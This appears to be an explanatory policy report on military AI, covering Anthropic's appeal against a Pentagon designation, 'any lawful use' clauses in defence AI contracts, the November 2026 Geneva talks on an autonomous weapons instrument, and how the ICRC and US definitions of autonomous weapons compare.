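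On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would discourage companies from building in safeguards. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation was still in force going into December. Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", but Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military had used it in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

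By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies, including xAI and Google, on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. In a January memorandum, Hegseth had told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days, so these companies presumably accepted something close to it, perhaps with safeguards of their own. A supplier that accepts such wording without exceptions adds no limits beyond those in law and policy. In that case, if Jensen is right about the law, whether a person must decide depends mostly on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

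### The talks in Geneva

A treaty would be harder to rewrite. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a text that most want.

Its review conference, held every five years, began on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Most states supported a legally binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that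 called for negotiations on an instrument. The resolution may have drawn more support because an instrument need not be binding.

Some delegations in Geneva would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument over two years. An expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are understandable, since the members had never before agreed to draft an instrument, and the two states that opposed binding rules can oppose them again in 2028.

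The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The table compares this proposal with the American directive of 2023.

| System | American directive | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends a target and a person approves the attack | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Drone steers itself to a target its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous, with no senior review | Not an autonomous weapon |
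| Supervised gun intercepts rockets aimed at a base | Allowed, with no senior review | Allowed, with restrictions |
| Drone searches for soldiers and attacks them without contact | Possible after senior review | Banned |

The ICRC's ban would therefore still allow most of what militaries can plausibly claim to need, including rocket defence and terminal guidance. Militaries would mainly lose the ability to attack enemy soldiers whom a drone can reach only after losing its link. A drone that searches for vehicles is harder to classify, because vehicles have people inside and the drone's software may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar terrain.

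The first row covers most of the machine learning that militaries use in targeting today. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". A treaty using that definition would not cover Maven, or Lavender as +972's sources described it, because an officer approved each attack. A military could therefore comply with a ban on autonomous weapons while its officers approved names after 20 seconds each, although the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution would still apply to those attacks.
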